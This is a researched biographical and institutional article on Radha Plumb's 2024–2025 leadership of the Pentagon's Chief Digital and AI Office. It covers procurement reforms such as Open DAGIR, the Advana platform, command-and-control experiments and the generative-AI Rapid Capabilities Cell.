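# Radha Plumb as Pentagon Chief Digital and AI Officer, 2024–2025

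## The office and Plumb's path to it, up to April 2024

Radha Iyengar Plumb is an American economist who ran the US Department of Defense's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) from April 2024 to January 2025. The abbreviation refers to both the office and its chief. Plumb was the second CDAO, after the computer scientist Craig Martell. She came from the Pentagon's acquisition side and had previously worked at universities, the RAND Corporation (a non-profit research institution), Facebook and Google. Her official Department of Defense biography, *Radha Iyengar Plumb*, gives her first day as 9 April 2024, but the Pentagon's earlier announcement gave 8 April.

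The chief commands no forces, and the office leaves most choices of particular AI applications to the people who will use them. The office also has little money by Pentagon standards. In the Center for Strategic and International Studies' *AI Transformation at the DOD* (2024), the transcript of a public interview with Plumb, the interviewer Gregory Allen put the office's research and development request for fiscal year 2025 at around $650 million. That is less than a tenth of one per cent of the more than $800 billion the department spends each year. The chief's influence comes from the policies that AI systems have to meet, the data platforms and test environments that the rest of the department shares, and the contracts through which the department buys commercial software.

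Plumb described the division of labour in that July 2024 interview. Research agencies and the services' laboratories work on specifically military technology. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) finds commercial technology and tests it for military use, often to fill a gap reported by a combatant command (a headquarters, such as Indo-Pacific Command, that directs operations in a region or for a function). The Army, Navy and Air Force hold most of the money and infrastructure. The CDAO, she said, sets policy and acquisition strategy, runs the platforms that make sense to buy once for everybody, and makes a few targeted investments for urgent needs.

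This scheme rested on Plumb's stated view that private companies lead in AI and that government spending is small next to private capital. This is especially true of generative AI, which produces text, images or code and includes large language models. Private companies build the frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models available at a given time. A military that wants to use them has to buy them, make its own data usable, and have a way to test the result.

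### Four organisations under one chief

The Pentagon had been trying to adopt AI for years before the office existed. Allen traced the effort to the Third Offset, a strategy Deputy Secretary Robert Work had introduced almost ten years earlier that centred on AI and autonomous systems, and to Project Maven, a flagship AI programme that began in 2017. By 2021 the work was spread across several parts of the department, including four listed in the CDAO's own history: the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, the Defense Digital Service, the Chief Data Officer, and the team behind Advana, a data analysis platform developed under the department's Comptroller.

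The AI center and, by law, the Chief Data Officer reported to the department's Chief Information Officer. The Defense Digital Service reported directly to the Secretary of Defense, and its leaders tended to believe that this was a large part of why they could finish projects quickly. A senior official who briefed reporters anonymously told Federal News Network in December 2021 that the department had set up three of these bodies to operate "as if the others don't exist". Their work overlapped in some places and left gaps in others, and nobody was in a position to set priorities across all of them.

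Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, ordered the merger in a memo of 8 December 2021. The new office absorbed the AI center entirely and became its legal successor. The Defense Digital Service would report through the new chief. Congress had placed the Chief Data Officer under the Chief Information Officer, so Hicks "operationally aligned" the job with the new office while the Pentagon prepared to ask for a change in the law. DefenseScoop also counts the Maven programme among the office's predecessors.

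The office was set up so that its chief would report directly to the deputy secretary, who runs the department day to day. Hicks later explained that the aim was an "empowered" chief, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)*. A later realignment ended the direct reporting line. Hicks set out the office's task in the Department of Defense memo *Initial Operating Capability of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer* of 1 February 2022, which accompanied the start of operations. The office was to get the department using AI quickly and widely enough to keep its military advantage.

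The office's authority was narrower than this very broad charge. The Chief Information Officer kept cybersecurity and IT infrastructure. The Department of Defense's *Memorandum on Role Clarity for the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer* left training and talent management with the under secretary for personnel, made the CDAO an "advocate" for the digital workforce, and required the CDAO to make sure that Advana and other financial data systems under its control passed audit. A chief who wanted to change how the services hired, bought or stored things would need other people's agreement, so the deputy secretary's backing mattered more than any provision of the charter.

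### What Martell left behind

Hicks appointed Martell in April 2022. He had been head of machine learning at Lyft, had held AI jobs at LinkedIn and Dropbox, and had taught computer science at the Naval Postgraduate School. Nextgov's *Pentagon names new top official for digital and AI* lists the office's main work over the next two years: it wrote a department-wide strategy for adopting data, analytics and AI, published a responsible AI toolkit for checking systems against Pentagon policy, and set up Task Force Lima to study what the military could do with generative AI.

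The strategy came out in November 2023, and its "AI Hierarchy of Needs" put the groundwork for large-scale AI first. Martell was also pursuing a data mesh, in which each part of an organisation keeps its own data but shares it by common standards. The office took over US Northern Command's Global Information Dominance Experiments, in which commands try out new software in repeated rounds. It also took over SUNet, an environment in which companies can try their software on non-classified government data. Allen, who had worked in the department, recalled how hard it had been to give a private company's algorithm any access to Pentagon data.

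The largest achievement claimed for the period was in Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2), the effort to combine data from all the services and allies for commanders. In the summer of 2023 Hicks challenged the office to produce a basic version by the end of the year, and in February 2024 she announced that the department had a "minimum viable capability". Because Hicks had set the target and oversaw the office, her announcement is good evidence that something was running but weaker evidence of how well it worked.

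Martell testified to a House Armed Services subcommittee on 22 March 2024. His *Statement for the Record* (Martell, 2024) presented the office as a union of the authorities and resources of four separate organisations. He left within weeks, and the Pentagon gave no reason at the time.

### An economist of violence

Plumb's training was quite different from Martell's. Firstpost's *Radha Iyengar Plumb chosen US Deputy Under Secretary of Defence* (2023) lists a bachelor's degree from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a master's and doctorate in economics from Princeton. Plumb then held a fellowship in health policy at Harvard and an assistant professorship at the London School of Economics. Publishing as Radha Iyengar, Plumb studied whether policies against crime, terrorism, sexual assault and violence between partners reduced violence.

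*Building Peace* (Iyengar, Monten and Hanson, 2011), a working paper on Iraq, illustrates the method by examining whether giving people jobs reduces an insurgency. In its model, a person divides time between legal work and fighting, both of which pay a wage. The wage for fighting is adjusted for how the person feels about it, which may be sympathy for the cause or a dislike of violence. If legal wages rise, people who were close to indifferent leave the insurgency. The insurgent group must then pay more for labour, so it shifts towards attacks that rely more on equipment than on people. But the members who stay are more committed, and if they prefer to attack soldiers, attacks on soldiers could rise even as total attacks fall. Theory alone cannot determine which effect is larger.

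The three researchers used data from early 2004 to the end of 2008 on the Commander's Emergency Response Program, a fund that US units in Iraq could spend on local reconstruction. Simply comparing spending with violence would mislead, because commanders may spend more, or less, where the fighting is worst. Some divisions favoured projects that employed many Iraqis while others favoured capital-heavy ones, and Congress authorised more money in some periods than in others. To get round the problem, the researchers compared how violence changed under the two kinds of division as funding rose and fell, controlling for fixed differences between districts.

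A 10 per cent increase in labour-related spending was associated with a fall of 15 to 20 per cent in labour-intensive insurgent violence and nearly 10 per cent in violence overall. Attacks that killed civilians declined, but attacks on the military, whose soldiers ran the programme, increased. The result depends on Iyengar and colleagues' explicit assumption that nothing else that affects violence changed differently between the two kinds of division over time. If the labour-favouring divisions also altered their patrols when the money came in, the estimated effect of the jobs would include the effect of the patrols.

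An earlier study, Iyengar (2007), *Does the Certainty of Arrest Reduce Domestic Violence?*, has held up less well. It used homicide data from 1976 to 2003 to examine US laws that require police to arrest suspected abusers, and estimated that killings between intimate partners rose by about 60 per cent in states that passed them. Iyengar proposed that victims stopped calling the police once a call made arrest certain. "For months I thought I must be coding something wrong," Iyengar recalled in Harvard Magazine's *Litmus Test for a Law*. Later checks ruled out unemployment, cuts in police funding and rises in other crime as explanations, but they could not have exposed a fault in the underlying data file.

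*Officer Discretion and Domestic Violence* (Isaacson, 2020) recounts that in 2019 the economists Yoo-Mi Chin and Scott Cunningham found an error in how the code merged population figures, and that the result lost its statistical significance once they fixed it. Their own paper, *Revisiting the effect of warrantless domestic violence arrest laws* (Chin and Cunningham, 2019), found no evidence that mandatory arrest laws had raised these homicides, but some evidence that laws which merely permit arrest had lowered killings of current and former spouses. Iyengar acknowledged the problem that year in a correction in the *Journal of Public Economics*, *Does the certainty of arrest reduce domestic violence?* (Iyengar, 2019), but by Isaacson's account maintained that the theoretical model was sound. The 60 per cent figure is no longer reliable.

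### From Afghanistan to RAND

In government, Plumb used the same skills on shorter deadlines. As a civilian in Afghanistan, Plumb did measurement and assessment for the team that advised the commander of the international force on counterinsurgency. In Washington, Plumb was policy adviser and chief of staff to the assistant secretary of defense for special operations, then director for personnel and readiness at the National Security Council. According to the Department of Defense's biography, Plumb played an "instrumental" part there in executive actions on sexual assault in the military. In 2014 and 2015 Plumb was deputy chief of staff to the deputy secretary of energy and led budget and policy reviews on modernising nuclear infrastructure and protecting the energy sector. These jobs involved moving decisions through a bureaucracy, which is a large part of running a Pentagon office.

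As a senior economist at RAND, Plumb worked on how the Defense Department measures readiness and security. The official biography describes Plumb as "lead author" of several reports there, including an influential study of what would follow if transgender people could serve openly. That description is wrong for this study. The title page of *Assessing the Implications of Allowing Transgender Personnel to Serve Openly* lists Agnes Gereben Schaefer first and Plumb, under the name Iyengar, second of seven authors. RAND's press release, *Impact of Transgender Personnel on Readiness and Health Care Costs* (2016), also names Schaefer as lead author and lists Iyengar among the "other authors".

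The Office of the Secretary of Defense had asked for the study while reviewing its policy. No rigorous count of transgender service members existed, so the team applied a range of estimates from other research and arrived at between 1,320 and 6,630 people in an active force of about 1.3 million. Treatment might make between 10 and 130 of them less able to deploy each year, and extra health care would cost $2.4 million to $8.4 million annually, an increase of about 0.13 per cent. The study's conclusion that the effect on readiness would be small holds at either end of the wide range for the number of transgender personnel.

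### Facebook and Google

Plumb then moved to the technology industry, as global head of policy analysis at Facebook and later as director of research and insights for trust and safety at Google, a field that deals with abuse, fraud and harmful content on a platform. The official biography gives only the titles of both jobs, and Lawfare's contributor page, *Radha Iyengar Plumb*, gives only the title of the Facebook job. Plumb told CSIS that the private-sector work was about using data to drive decisions within companies and to improve their business, but did not mention a specific product, study or decision.

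In these two jobs, Plumb probably saw how large technology companies use data and learned their vocabulary and habits. Nothing in these descriptions suggests that Plumb built machine-learning systems, as Martell had.

### Under Hicks, and into acquisition

Plumb came to the Pentagon with Hicks in 2021 and served as the deputy secretary's chief of staff. She ran the executive staff and made sure the decision-making meetings Hicks led reflected the leadership's priorities. At some point she was also acting deputy director of administration and management. Modernisation was a priority for Hicks, and Plumb recalled early work on departmental "data decrees" as part of it. The CDAO took shape in the same period, but Hicks gave the detailed planning to another adviser, James Mitre.

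President Joe Biden nominated Plumb in June 2022 to be deputy under secretary of defense for acquisition and sustainment. The Senate confirmed her in April 2023 by 68 votes to 30, Firstpost reported. The deputy answers to the under secretary for almost everything involved in buying military equipment and keeping it working: contracts, logistics, bases, energy for operations, the acquisition workforce, and defence against chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The job also covers the defence industrial base, the companies that make what the military buys.

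Plumb held the post for a year. When Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin announced her move to the CDAO, he singled out her work on the industrial base and supply chains. He cited no particular contract or decision, and praise in an appointment notice is weak evidence of how well someone did a job. Her experience is easier to connect with her next role. Plumb told CSIS that people tend to concentrate on the "cool technology pieces", when much of the government's work is finding the acquisition route that gets a technology into the department.

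Plumb also knew the office already. In GovCIO Media & Research's *Defense Department Names New Chief AI Officer*, Martell said Plumb had been "right alongside me" in senior meetings and working groups for the past year, and expected a seamless handover. That July, Plumb credited Martell with a strong technical foundation. Plumb thought the office now had to concentrate on infrastructure large enough for the whole department and a way of buying commercial technology to run on it.

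## Changing how the Pentagon buys and shares software, April to December 2024

In the July 2024 interview with CSIS, Plumb said that because private companies led in AI, the government had to supply usable data, a place to develop and test software, and a way to buy what works. She also thought that comparing US government spending on AI with that of rival governments was misleading because it leaves out private investment.

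The office called the development and testing part "AI scaffolding". It consists of computing power, labelled data (examples people have marked up so that a model can learn from them), tests, and the documents a system needs before the services can buy it in quantity. Alpha-1 was an attempt to assemble all of this for autonomous systems. It built on SUNet, the existing test environment for companies' software. Plumb wanted to take one use of AI from data to fielding, see what got in the way, and then do the same for others.

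Allen counted $150 million for AI scaffolding and $198 million for "foundational enablers", which include SUNet, in the office's research and development request of roughly $650 million. He asked whether that could serve a department of three million people. Plumb called it seed money, saying the office would pay for the first uses and the services would share the cost once they saw the value. In July 2024 she could cite interest from the services and commands, and a new agreement with DIU on Replicator, a programme to field autonomous systems quickly and in large numbers, but she could not yet cite any services paying for Alpha-1.

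### Prioritize, pace, pause

Allen also suggested that the office had too many jobs. Plumb replied that in her first 30 days she had told each director who reported to her to sort their work under three headings. "Prioritize" was for work the office had to finish. "Pace" was for useful work that could go more slowly and whose staff could be moved to a priority if needed. "Pause" was for work that could wait or that another organisation might do better, though she stressed that pausing a project did not mean cancelling it.

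Plumb did not list what went under each heading. In December 2024, in DefenseScoop's *CDAO, the Pentagon's AI-accelerating office, undergoing restructuring before presidential transition*, she said she had "put a lot of things on hold" and moved many decisions up to her own level. The best-documented pause affected the Advana data platform. In June 2024 the office stopped new development there to improve the interface and strengthen the underlying architecture, according to Defense One's *Pentagon reductions set back critical AI-data platform* (2025). Plumb also brought in new deputies, including Eugene Kuznetsov from Naval Special Warfare, to run the shared platforms, and Jock Padgett from the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, to run command-and-control work (Vincent, *Pentagon's new CDAO unveils fresh hires on her leadership team*).

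### Open DAGIR: splitting one purchase into three

Plumb told CSIS that the department traditionally bought user-facing software and its back end together. A command that wanted a screen on which an officer could pick a target and pass it to a unit able to strike it would also buy the connections to sensors and the software that manages the data. A second command with a different problem then had to buy another back end or return to the first company.

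At the end of May 2024, the office announced Plumb's alternative, Open Data and Applications Government-owned Interoperable Repositories (Open DAGIR). It splits the purchase into data infrastructure, licences for finished applications, and prototypes.

The data infrastructure connects, stores and organises information so that many programs can use it. The government owns the data, while a contractor builds and runs the software that manages it and must give other companies' programs access. Breaking Defense's *Open DAGIR* reported from an official briefing that the contractor for command and control is Palantir, a data integration company. The Department of Defense's *CDAO Announces New Approach to Scaling Data, Analytics and AI Capabilities* describes the infrastructure as government-owned too. This doesn't necessarily mean the government owns the contractor's underlying code, since the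 department also promises in the announcement to preserve industry's intellectual property.

The Pentagon buys department-wide licences for finished applications that many people need. Plumb compared these to Word or Excel, which it would make little sense to buy separately for every 50 employees. The company keeps its intellectual property and sells the right to use the product. The office sets the contract ceiling high enough for the military services and commands to add their own money, and the larger order should lower the price per user.

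The office uses prototypes for problems that no finished product solves. A combatant command describes the gap, companies offer software, and the office tests it with its intended users. The contract is usually an "other transaction", which avoids much of the ordinary procurement process. The office speeds up selection through its Tradewinds marketplace, where companies submit short videos about their products and assessors score them. This assessment counts as a formal competition, so a government buyer can go directly to a contract. A prototype that meets its requirements can qualify for a longer production contract or a place among the department-wide licences.

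Intellectual property is most difficult here because a small developer has to plug its program into a system that a much larger company runs. Plumb's answer was to negotiate terms among the developer, the infrastructure contractor and the government. The terms would protect the developer's code and give the government ownership of its data and some intermediate products. A team spent six weeks from 1 June working out the details before presenting them to companies in July. Project Linchpin, an Army AI programme, had already tried to turn words like "open" into contract language the government could enforce.

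Plumb told CSIS that some prototypes should die in the "valley of death", the defence industry's name for the gap between a successful prototype and a funded programme. She said some software should be funded for three to five years and then replaced with something better.

The first awards showed a difficulty with the scheme, because one company, Palantir, ran the data infrastructure, sold the main application on it, and had the contract for letting competitors in. In the week of the launch, Palantir won a five-year contract worth up to $480 million for its Maven Smart System, which puts military data on a shared digital map and helps users find targets. Defense Daily reported that officials gave Maven as their example of a finished application. Palantir also won the prototype agreement for bringing other companies' software into the system, which took 30 days through Tradewinds, according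 to Nextgov's *Pentagon's AI office awards Palantir a contract to create a data-sharing ecosystem* (2024).

### Lilt: a partial example

Lilt, a California company that makes AI translation software, won a January 2023 prototype agreement worth up to $1,033,833 in an open competition, according to the contracts database HigherGov. Working with DIU, the company added specialised vocabularies for translating foreign technical documents. In December 2024, after an industry day with DIU, Plumb's office announced a contract to extend the software to hundreds of users across the Army, Navy and Air Force (CDAO, 2024).

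The contract's price is not public. *LILT Receives Award to Address Intelligence and Foreign Language Challenges* (Yarborough, 2024), a company press release, calls it a "multi-million dollar contract". The office gave a figure of $5 million for GigEagle, another DIU prototype, which matches personnel with jobs that need their skills.

Open DAGIR was supposed to make it routine for software to move from competitive prototype to wider use, as Lilt's did. Plumb also told DefenseScoop about a translation service, almost certainly Lilt's, that DIU had tested and the military services had planned to fund in a few years. Her office bought it early so that users would not have to wait two years. She thought they would reach it through Advana, and later through Maven as well. This fits the idea of separate applications on shared infrastructure.

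But Lilt won its prototype agreement through DIU more than a year before Open DAGIR existed, and there is no sign that it submitted a Tradewinds video or was tested in the office's own experiments. Hundreds of users is also far short of a department-wide licence. The partnership with DIU, called "Speed-to-Scale", explains the purchase at least as well as Open DAGIR does.

The software did help at least one customer, an Army school that teaches officers from Latin America and the Caribbean. The school used to need a year to translate its staff officer course into Spanish. In 2025 it translated the whole curriculum in a few weeks, according to DefenseScoop's *CDAO invests in AI-enabled translation for military-wide use*. The example comes from a press release and includes no measure of the translation's quality.

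### Command and control: what Plumb inherited

CJADC2, the Pentagon's effort to combine data for commanders, is meant to replace copying data between systems by hand. Plumb recalled doing this "swivel chair" work in Afghanistan, where she entered numbers at one computer, then turned to another and entered them again. A headquarters that works this way cannot keep up with thousands of sensors. CJADC2 has no single system or end point. The Pentagon requested more than $1.4 billion for it in fiscal year 2025.

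The office's main tool for it was the Global Information Dominance Experiments (GIDE). About every 90 days, a software engineer, a data scientist and a military operator sat together and tried to complete a kill chain, the steps from finding a target to striking it and assessing the result. They fixed what failed and tested again. Plumb contrasted this with the older practice of designing a product for one or two years, testing it for another one or two, and only then giving it to a command.

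By Plumb's account, Hicks declared a "minimum viable capability" in December 2023, about two months before the public announcement. "Capability" meant that an operator had to carry out a real mission with the software. Plumb told CSIS that the work took about 12 months and would normally have taken the department years. Martell's office and the commands deserve most of the credit for that year's work. Plumb was then in the acquisition office, and there is no public record of her having a specific part in it. In May 2024 she described her own task as making such gains last (Clark, 2024, *DOD's AI Chief Aims to Build on Long Strides in Delivering Capabilities*).

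Plumb added a route from experiment to purchase. In July 2024 her office brought companies together to hear the lessons of GIDE rounds 5 to 11 and how Open DAGIR would bring in their software, as the CDAO (2024) announced. The clearest result was a $100 million production agreement in December 2024 with Anduril, a defence technology company, whose software lets units in the field share data without sending everything through a central headquarters. The office had tested the software in GIDE, and outside developers can connect to it, according to the CDAO's *DoD Chief Digital and AI Office Announces Award of Edge Data Integration* (2024). GovCon Wire reported that the government committed about $33 million at the outset. Plumb's office can take credit for moving Anduril's prototype into production, but the prototype was already three years old and her office did not find it.

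*Defense Command and Control* (2025), by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), reports that US Central Command could identify and act on ten times as many targets in 24 hours after adopting methods from a GIDE experiment. The figure comes from the command itself and measures volume, so it shows an improvement only if the identifications are as accurate as before. A less dramatic gain may be easier to trust. After the Chief Digital and AI Office joined two large data systems, planners could see at once whether supplies would support a proposed operation, instead of comparing documents and slides by hand.

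More broadly, GAO found that the Pentagon had no framework to guide CJADC2 spending or measure progress, and officials at several combatant commands could not say how their projects contributed. Lessons from the experiments reached few people outside them. Excessive classification blocked data sharing, and CJADC2's leaders told GAO that solving such problems was beyond their purview. The audit ran from December 2022 to April 2025, so these findings cover Martell's time as well as Plumb's. But the office co-chaired the team responsible for coordinating CJADC2, and Plumb's emphasis on trying things quickly did not by itself provide the missing framework. The team finished a requirements document in October 2024, which GAO considered a step forward.

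### The plan for Advana and what replaced it

Advana was a harder case for Open DAGIR because it already had a contractor and many users. Booz Allen Hamilton, a consultancy, had held a five-year contract worth up to $674 million since 2021, and by 2023 more than 72,000 people used the platform. Plumb called it "a victim of its own success". Her office planned to split it into one part for urgent and often classified military needs and another for slower business records, with data still passing between them. The office also wanted to replace the single contract with 50 to 70 contracts worth up to $15 billion over ten years, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon May Award 70 AI Contracts Under Advana Recompete*.

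The office released a draft solicitation in November 2024, two months before Plumb left. The new administration cancelled it in July 2025, according to Washington Technology's *Pentagon halts $15B Advana recompete draft solicitation* (2025). Defense One found that by then the office had lost nearly 60 per cent of its workers, including two of the platform's top architects, and that promised upgrades had been delayed repeatedly. A defense official called claims of dysfunction "unfounded".

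No company won work under the plan, so there is no way to tell whether dozens of suppliers would have served Advana better than one. The June 2024 pause looks riskier in hindsight because it delayed development on a strained platform while the larger repairs depended on a competition and on staff that a new administration could cut.

Part of Open DAGIR's design returned in January 2026, when Deputy Secretary Stephen Feinberg ordered the office to divide Advana into a shared data layer called the War Data Platform, a version for financial management, and a programme for everything else. *Transforming Advana to Accelerate Artificial Intelligence and Enhance Auditability* (2026), from the Department of War (the Pentagon's newer name), does not mention Open DAGIR, but it separates data from applications in much the same way.

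The government bought the core work quite differently, giving it to one company, Accenture Federal Services, on 25 June 2026 in a five-year order worth up to $821 million. A former senior defense official complained in DefenseScoop's *War Data Platform integration plans under scrutiny* (2026) that this repeated the old consulting model with many of the same people. The Pentagon answered that more than 50 companies had been eligible to compete, that the first results were due within six months, and that it would move to fixed prices as the requirements settled. The complaint is reasonable but not yet established, since the critic was anonymous and the order was only weeks old.

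Auditors have reached mixed conclusions about the platform itself. The DoD Inspector General's *Audit of Interface Controls Over the DoW's Advancing Analytics Repository* (2026) examined the 387 systems that feed the platform non-financial data. The office had connected 78 of them without first having a data-sharing agreement, and it did not check whether data arrived complete and accurate. Of 29 users with special access rights, 26 had received them without accurate and complete request forms. Officials blamed staff shortages and said they had not thought the standards applied to every system. The second explanation matters for judging Plumb's tenure because the 2025 cuts cannot account for it. The office signed one of the missing agreements in October 2024, during the audit, for a system connected in 2021. Ten of the inspector general's twelve recommendations remained unresolved in May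 2026.

DefenseScoop's *Advana updates left out of annual Pentagon financial report* (2026) reported that Advana had failed its fiscal 2025 controls audit. The Department of War (2026) announced that Advana's successor then passed a controls audit covering November 2025 to June 2026. The later result is progress, but it concerns controls over financial reporting and does not address the inspector general's findings about other data.

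### Did separate layers reduce dependence on single vendors?

CDAO's *Open DAGIR* says the scheme is "not about a single company or product". Spending on Maven, however, has moved toward one company, Palantir. *Pentagon Expands Use of Palantir AI in New Defense Contract* (2026) lists an expansion of roughly $100 million later in 2024 and a further increase of up to $795 million in 2025. Officials told DefenseScoop (2025) that the second increase was a response to growing demand from combatant commands. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reported that by March 2026 every combatant command used the system and Feinberg had decided to make it a "program of record", which gives it a stable place in the budget.

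Demand on that scale suggests that commanders find Maven useful, and a department can reasonably buy more of what works. But that demand also makes Palantir harder to replace. Government ownership of the data should make it possible to change contractors, and Breaking Defense noted in 2024 that the Pentagon could in theory replace Palantir in the data layer, the application, or both. Two years later it had not replaced Palantir in either. Advana's core work passed from Booz Allen to Accenture, but through an ordinary competition for a single supplier. Anduril's award added another company for data in the field but did not let commanders choose between rival suppliers there.

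Open DAGIR could still have reduced dependence for applications, where Plumb most wanted competition. In January 2025 the CDAO (2025) reported that outside companies had clear routes into Maven and a more accessible place to develop software for it, but did not say how many outside applications the commands were using. The office promised a first draft of metrics for the following week, days before Plumb's departure.

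## The AI Rapid Capabilities Cell and what followed, December 2024 to 2026

Open DAGIR gave the Pentagon a way to buy software but did not settle what the department should do with generative AI. Hicks had assigned that question to Task Force Lima, which she set up inside the CDAO in August 2023 for a planned 18 months. Navy Captain Manuel Xavier Lugo led the task force.

The task force reviewed hundreds of workflows that generative AI might improve and sorted them into 15 areas. Eight were for warfighting: command and control, operational planning, logistics, weapons development and testing, uncrewed and autonomous systems, intelligence, information operations, and cyber operations. The other seven were administrative: finance, human resources, supply chains, health care information, legal compliance, procurement, and software development and cybersecurity. These areas cover most of what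 the Pentagon does, so the list was less useful for setting priorities than for cataloguing possible uses.

Lugo's group also built a network of more than 800 people in the department, universities and industry. It gave military units information and set limits, but let them decide what to try. Lugo said in GovCIO Media & Research's *DOD Wants to Accelerate GenAI With AI Rapid Capabilities Cell* that the biggest lesson was the need to keep people involved in any workflow that used the technology.

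By the time the task force finished, many units were running pilots. Even the most advanced pilots were short of computing power, according to CDAO's *Task Force Lima Executive Summary* (2024). The models sometimes made things up and could not explain their answers, and the department's buying rules suited hardware better than software that needs continual testing. The task force recommended more pilots with embedded testers, provisional security approvals for language models on the main cloud services, and licences for frontier models. It wanted the Pentagon to do its own research only where commercial products fell short. It also recommended expanding the department's secure experimental chatbots, such as NIPRGPT and CamoGPT, so that staff would not type sensitive information into public ones.

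The CDAO then recommended closing the task force and dividing its work among permanent offices. On 11 December 2024 Plumb announced the closure and launched the AI Rapid Capabilities Cell in its place. She said the task force had made recommendations within 12 months that were concrete enough for the office to move to "actual execution". Breaking Defense's *Pentagon launches new generative AI ‘cell’ with $100M for pilots, experiments* pointed out that the full 18 months would have ended after Plumb and the other Biden appointees had left. Closing the task force early let her set up its successor herself, which may have been another reason to hurry.

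### How the cell was meant to work

The cell was part of the CDAO and partnered with DIU. A small team would pick a promising use from the 15 areas and test it with a combatant command or another part of the department in 90-day rounds, some of them within the GIDE experiments. The team would then judge whether the tool helped its users and whether the department could expand and maintain it. If so, the office or one of the military services would buy it more widely. If not, the team could drop it and try something else.

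Plumb would not say when the first tools would reach ordinary users, because that depended on how they performed. As a guide to the pace, she pointed to the basic version of CJADC2, which she said had taken nine to 12 months. Plumb explained in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon sunsets generative AI task force, launches rapid capabilities cell* that the pilots were also meant to show how much computing power and what kinds of data the department would need for generative AI on a large scale, which even a failed pilot could help do.

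The cell had $100 million from the research budgets for fiscal years 2024 and 2025. Breaking Defense reported how Plumb planned to divide it:

| Amount | Purpose | Promised timing |
|---|---|---|
| $40 million | Awards to small and non-traditional companies, from about 400 initial applications | Mid-January 2025 |
| $35 million | Four pilots of frontier models, two for military operations and two for administration | "Immediately" |
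| $20 million | Computing power and four "sandboxes" (closed environments for building and testing AI), one each with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle | Two in January 2025, two by summer |
| $5 million | Tests by commands during GIDE, with feedback to developers | No separate date |

This was a lot of money by the office's standards, but it was only enough to find out what worked. Wider use would need money from the military services or later budgets.

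### Reorganising weeks before a handover

The cell was part of a larger reorganisation that Plumb wanted in place by 6 January 2025, two weeks before Donald Trump took office. Two small teams, the new cell and an existing one for command and control, would report directly to the chief. Each would solve a pressing problem for a command and then pass the solution to a new Scaled Capabilities directorate, which ran the shared platforms and supported their users. Plumb told DefenseScoop that the small teams "should work themselves out of a business". She gave the example of Maven, which the command-and-control team had spread to several commands. The platforms staff would eventually take it over, though she had no date.

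Plumb explained the design by saying that the office needed a closer connection between what commands asked for and what its platforms provided, and needed to think about large-scale use from the start of a project. On the timing, she said the department must not lose time "during a baton pass between administrations". As a political appointee, Plumb was leaving, but the career staff would remain, and her principal deputy, Margie Palmieri, would serve as acting chief. After six months of heavy recruitment, the office was almost fully staffed. Plumb also expected both parties to keep supporting military AI.

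She was right about the political support, but the plan also depended on staff staying. Parts of the new structure also lacked permanent leaders. Plumb was still in the final stages of choosing a director for the cell, and DIU had recommended the candidate. A new team overseeing the office's budget was also working without a permanent director in January, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD's AI hub assembles new budget and programming cell*.

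### The office loses its people

Douglas Matty became the new administration's first permanent chief in spring 2025. By then many senior officials had left or were about to leave. DefenseScoop's *CDAO’s future uncertain as slew of top leaders and tech staffers depart* lists Jock Padgett, whom Plumb had hired for command and control, and Garrett Berntsen, the deputy for mission analytics. Both had run main parts of her new structure. Matt Strohmeyer, who led GIDE, and Bonnie Evangelista, the acting deputy for acquisitions and assurance, had also left. So had the director of the Defense Digital Service and her team.

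Some staff left through the administration's programmes to shrink the federal workforce, and others left by choice. One official, speaking anonymously, called the office "clearly in crisis". Several officials said the government was considering merging it with other bodies such as DIU. A defense official replied that many of the changes matched staff to the office's functions, and that people with their experience naturally had opportunities in the private sector.

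The office also abolished its chief technology officer's directorate, which had received more than $340 million in fiscal 2024. An official told DefenseScoop, in *Pentagon’s AI office eliminates CTO directorate in pursuit of ‘efficiencies’*, that this would have little effect because every other directorate had its own technical staff. The official would not say where the directorate's people and money had gone. Defense One found that the office lost nearly 60 per cent of its workers. These changes make it hard to judge Plumb's structure, because it barely had time to operate with the staff she had designed it for.

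### What became of the cell's promises

About half a year after the launch, the cell was only just expecting work on prototypes for the four pilots to begin, according to SIGNAL Media's *Novel DoD Group Begins Prototype Production*. Jonathan Elliott, the cell's acting director and former deputy director, said that its leaders wanted to deliver the prototypes within the year and that testing would continue throughout development instead of coming at the end. Classification rules prevented him from describing the uses in detail.

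Elliott also spoke at a conference on 4 June 2025, where he described the cell's purpose and said that chatbots were bringing large productivity gains, but MeriTalk reported no measurements from the pilots. The office's own web page, CDAO's *AI Rapid Capabilities Cell*, lists no pilot results, sandbox openings or small-company awards, so it is unclear whether the sandboxes opened or the companies received their $40 million. There may be good reasons to keep the military pilots secret, but it is harder to see why the office would need to do so for the two administrative ones.

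Larger contracts for frontier AI soon followed. In June 2025 the office gave OpenAI a prototype agreement worth up to $200 million, and in July it announced awards of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google and xAI. The companies would develop "agentic" workflows, in which an AI system carries out a series of steps with little supervision. The government could spend at most $800 million across the four awards. It initially committed just under $2 million to OpenAI, according to Breaking Defense's *‘OpenAI For Government’ launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO* (2025).

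The cell may well have had a part in these contracts, which Plumb's successor signed, but at most it did preparatory work. Elliott had said the prototypes would be built under a contract, and OpenAI's agreement came at about the time he expected the work to begin. The agreement also covered both warfighting and administration, as the cell's pilots did. But the announcement by the CDAO (2025) attributes the contracts to the office's own contracting authority and does not mention the cell. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon tapping OpenAI, other vendors for ‘frontier AI’ projects* includes the cell's list of uses as background but does not link it to the award.

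### The argument over where the office belongs

In mid-August 2025 Deputy Secretary Feinberg placed the office under Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering and the department's chief technology officer, so its chief no longer reported directly to the deputy secretary. Feinberg argued that the change would join research to deployment and create a "powerful innovation engine", according to DefenseScoop's *Feinberg orders major shakeup in Pentagon’s AI enterprise*. He gave Michael's staff 60 days to write an AI strategy and 120 days to recommend who should run Advana and Maven. The department released its strategy in January 2026, about three months after the first deadline, though Feinberg may have received a version earlier.

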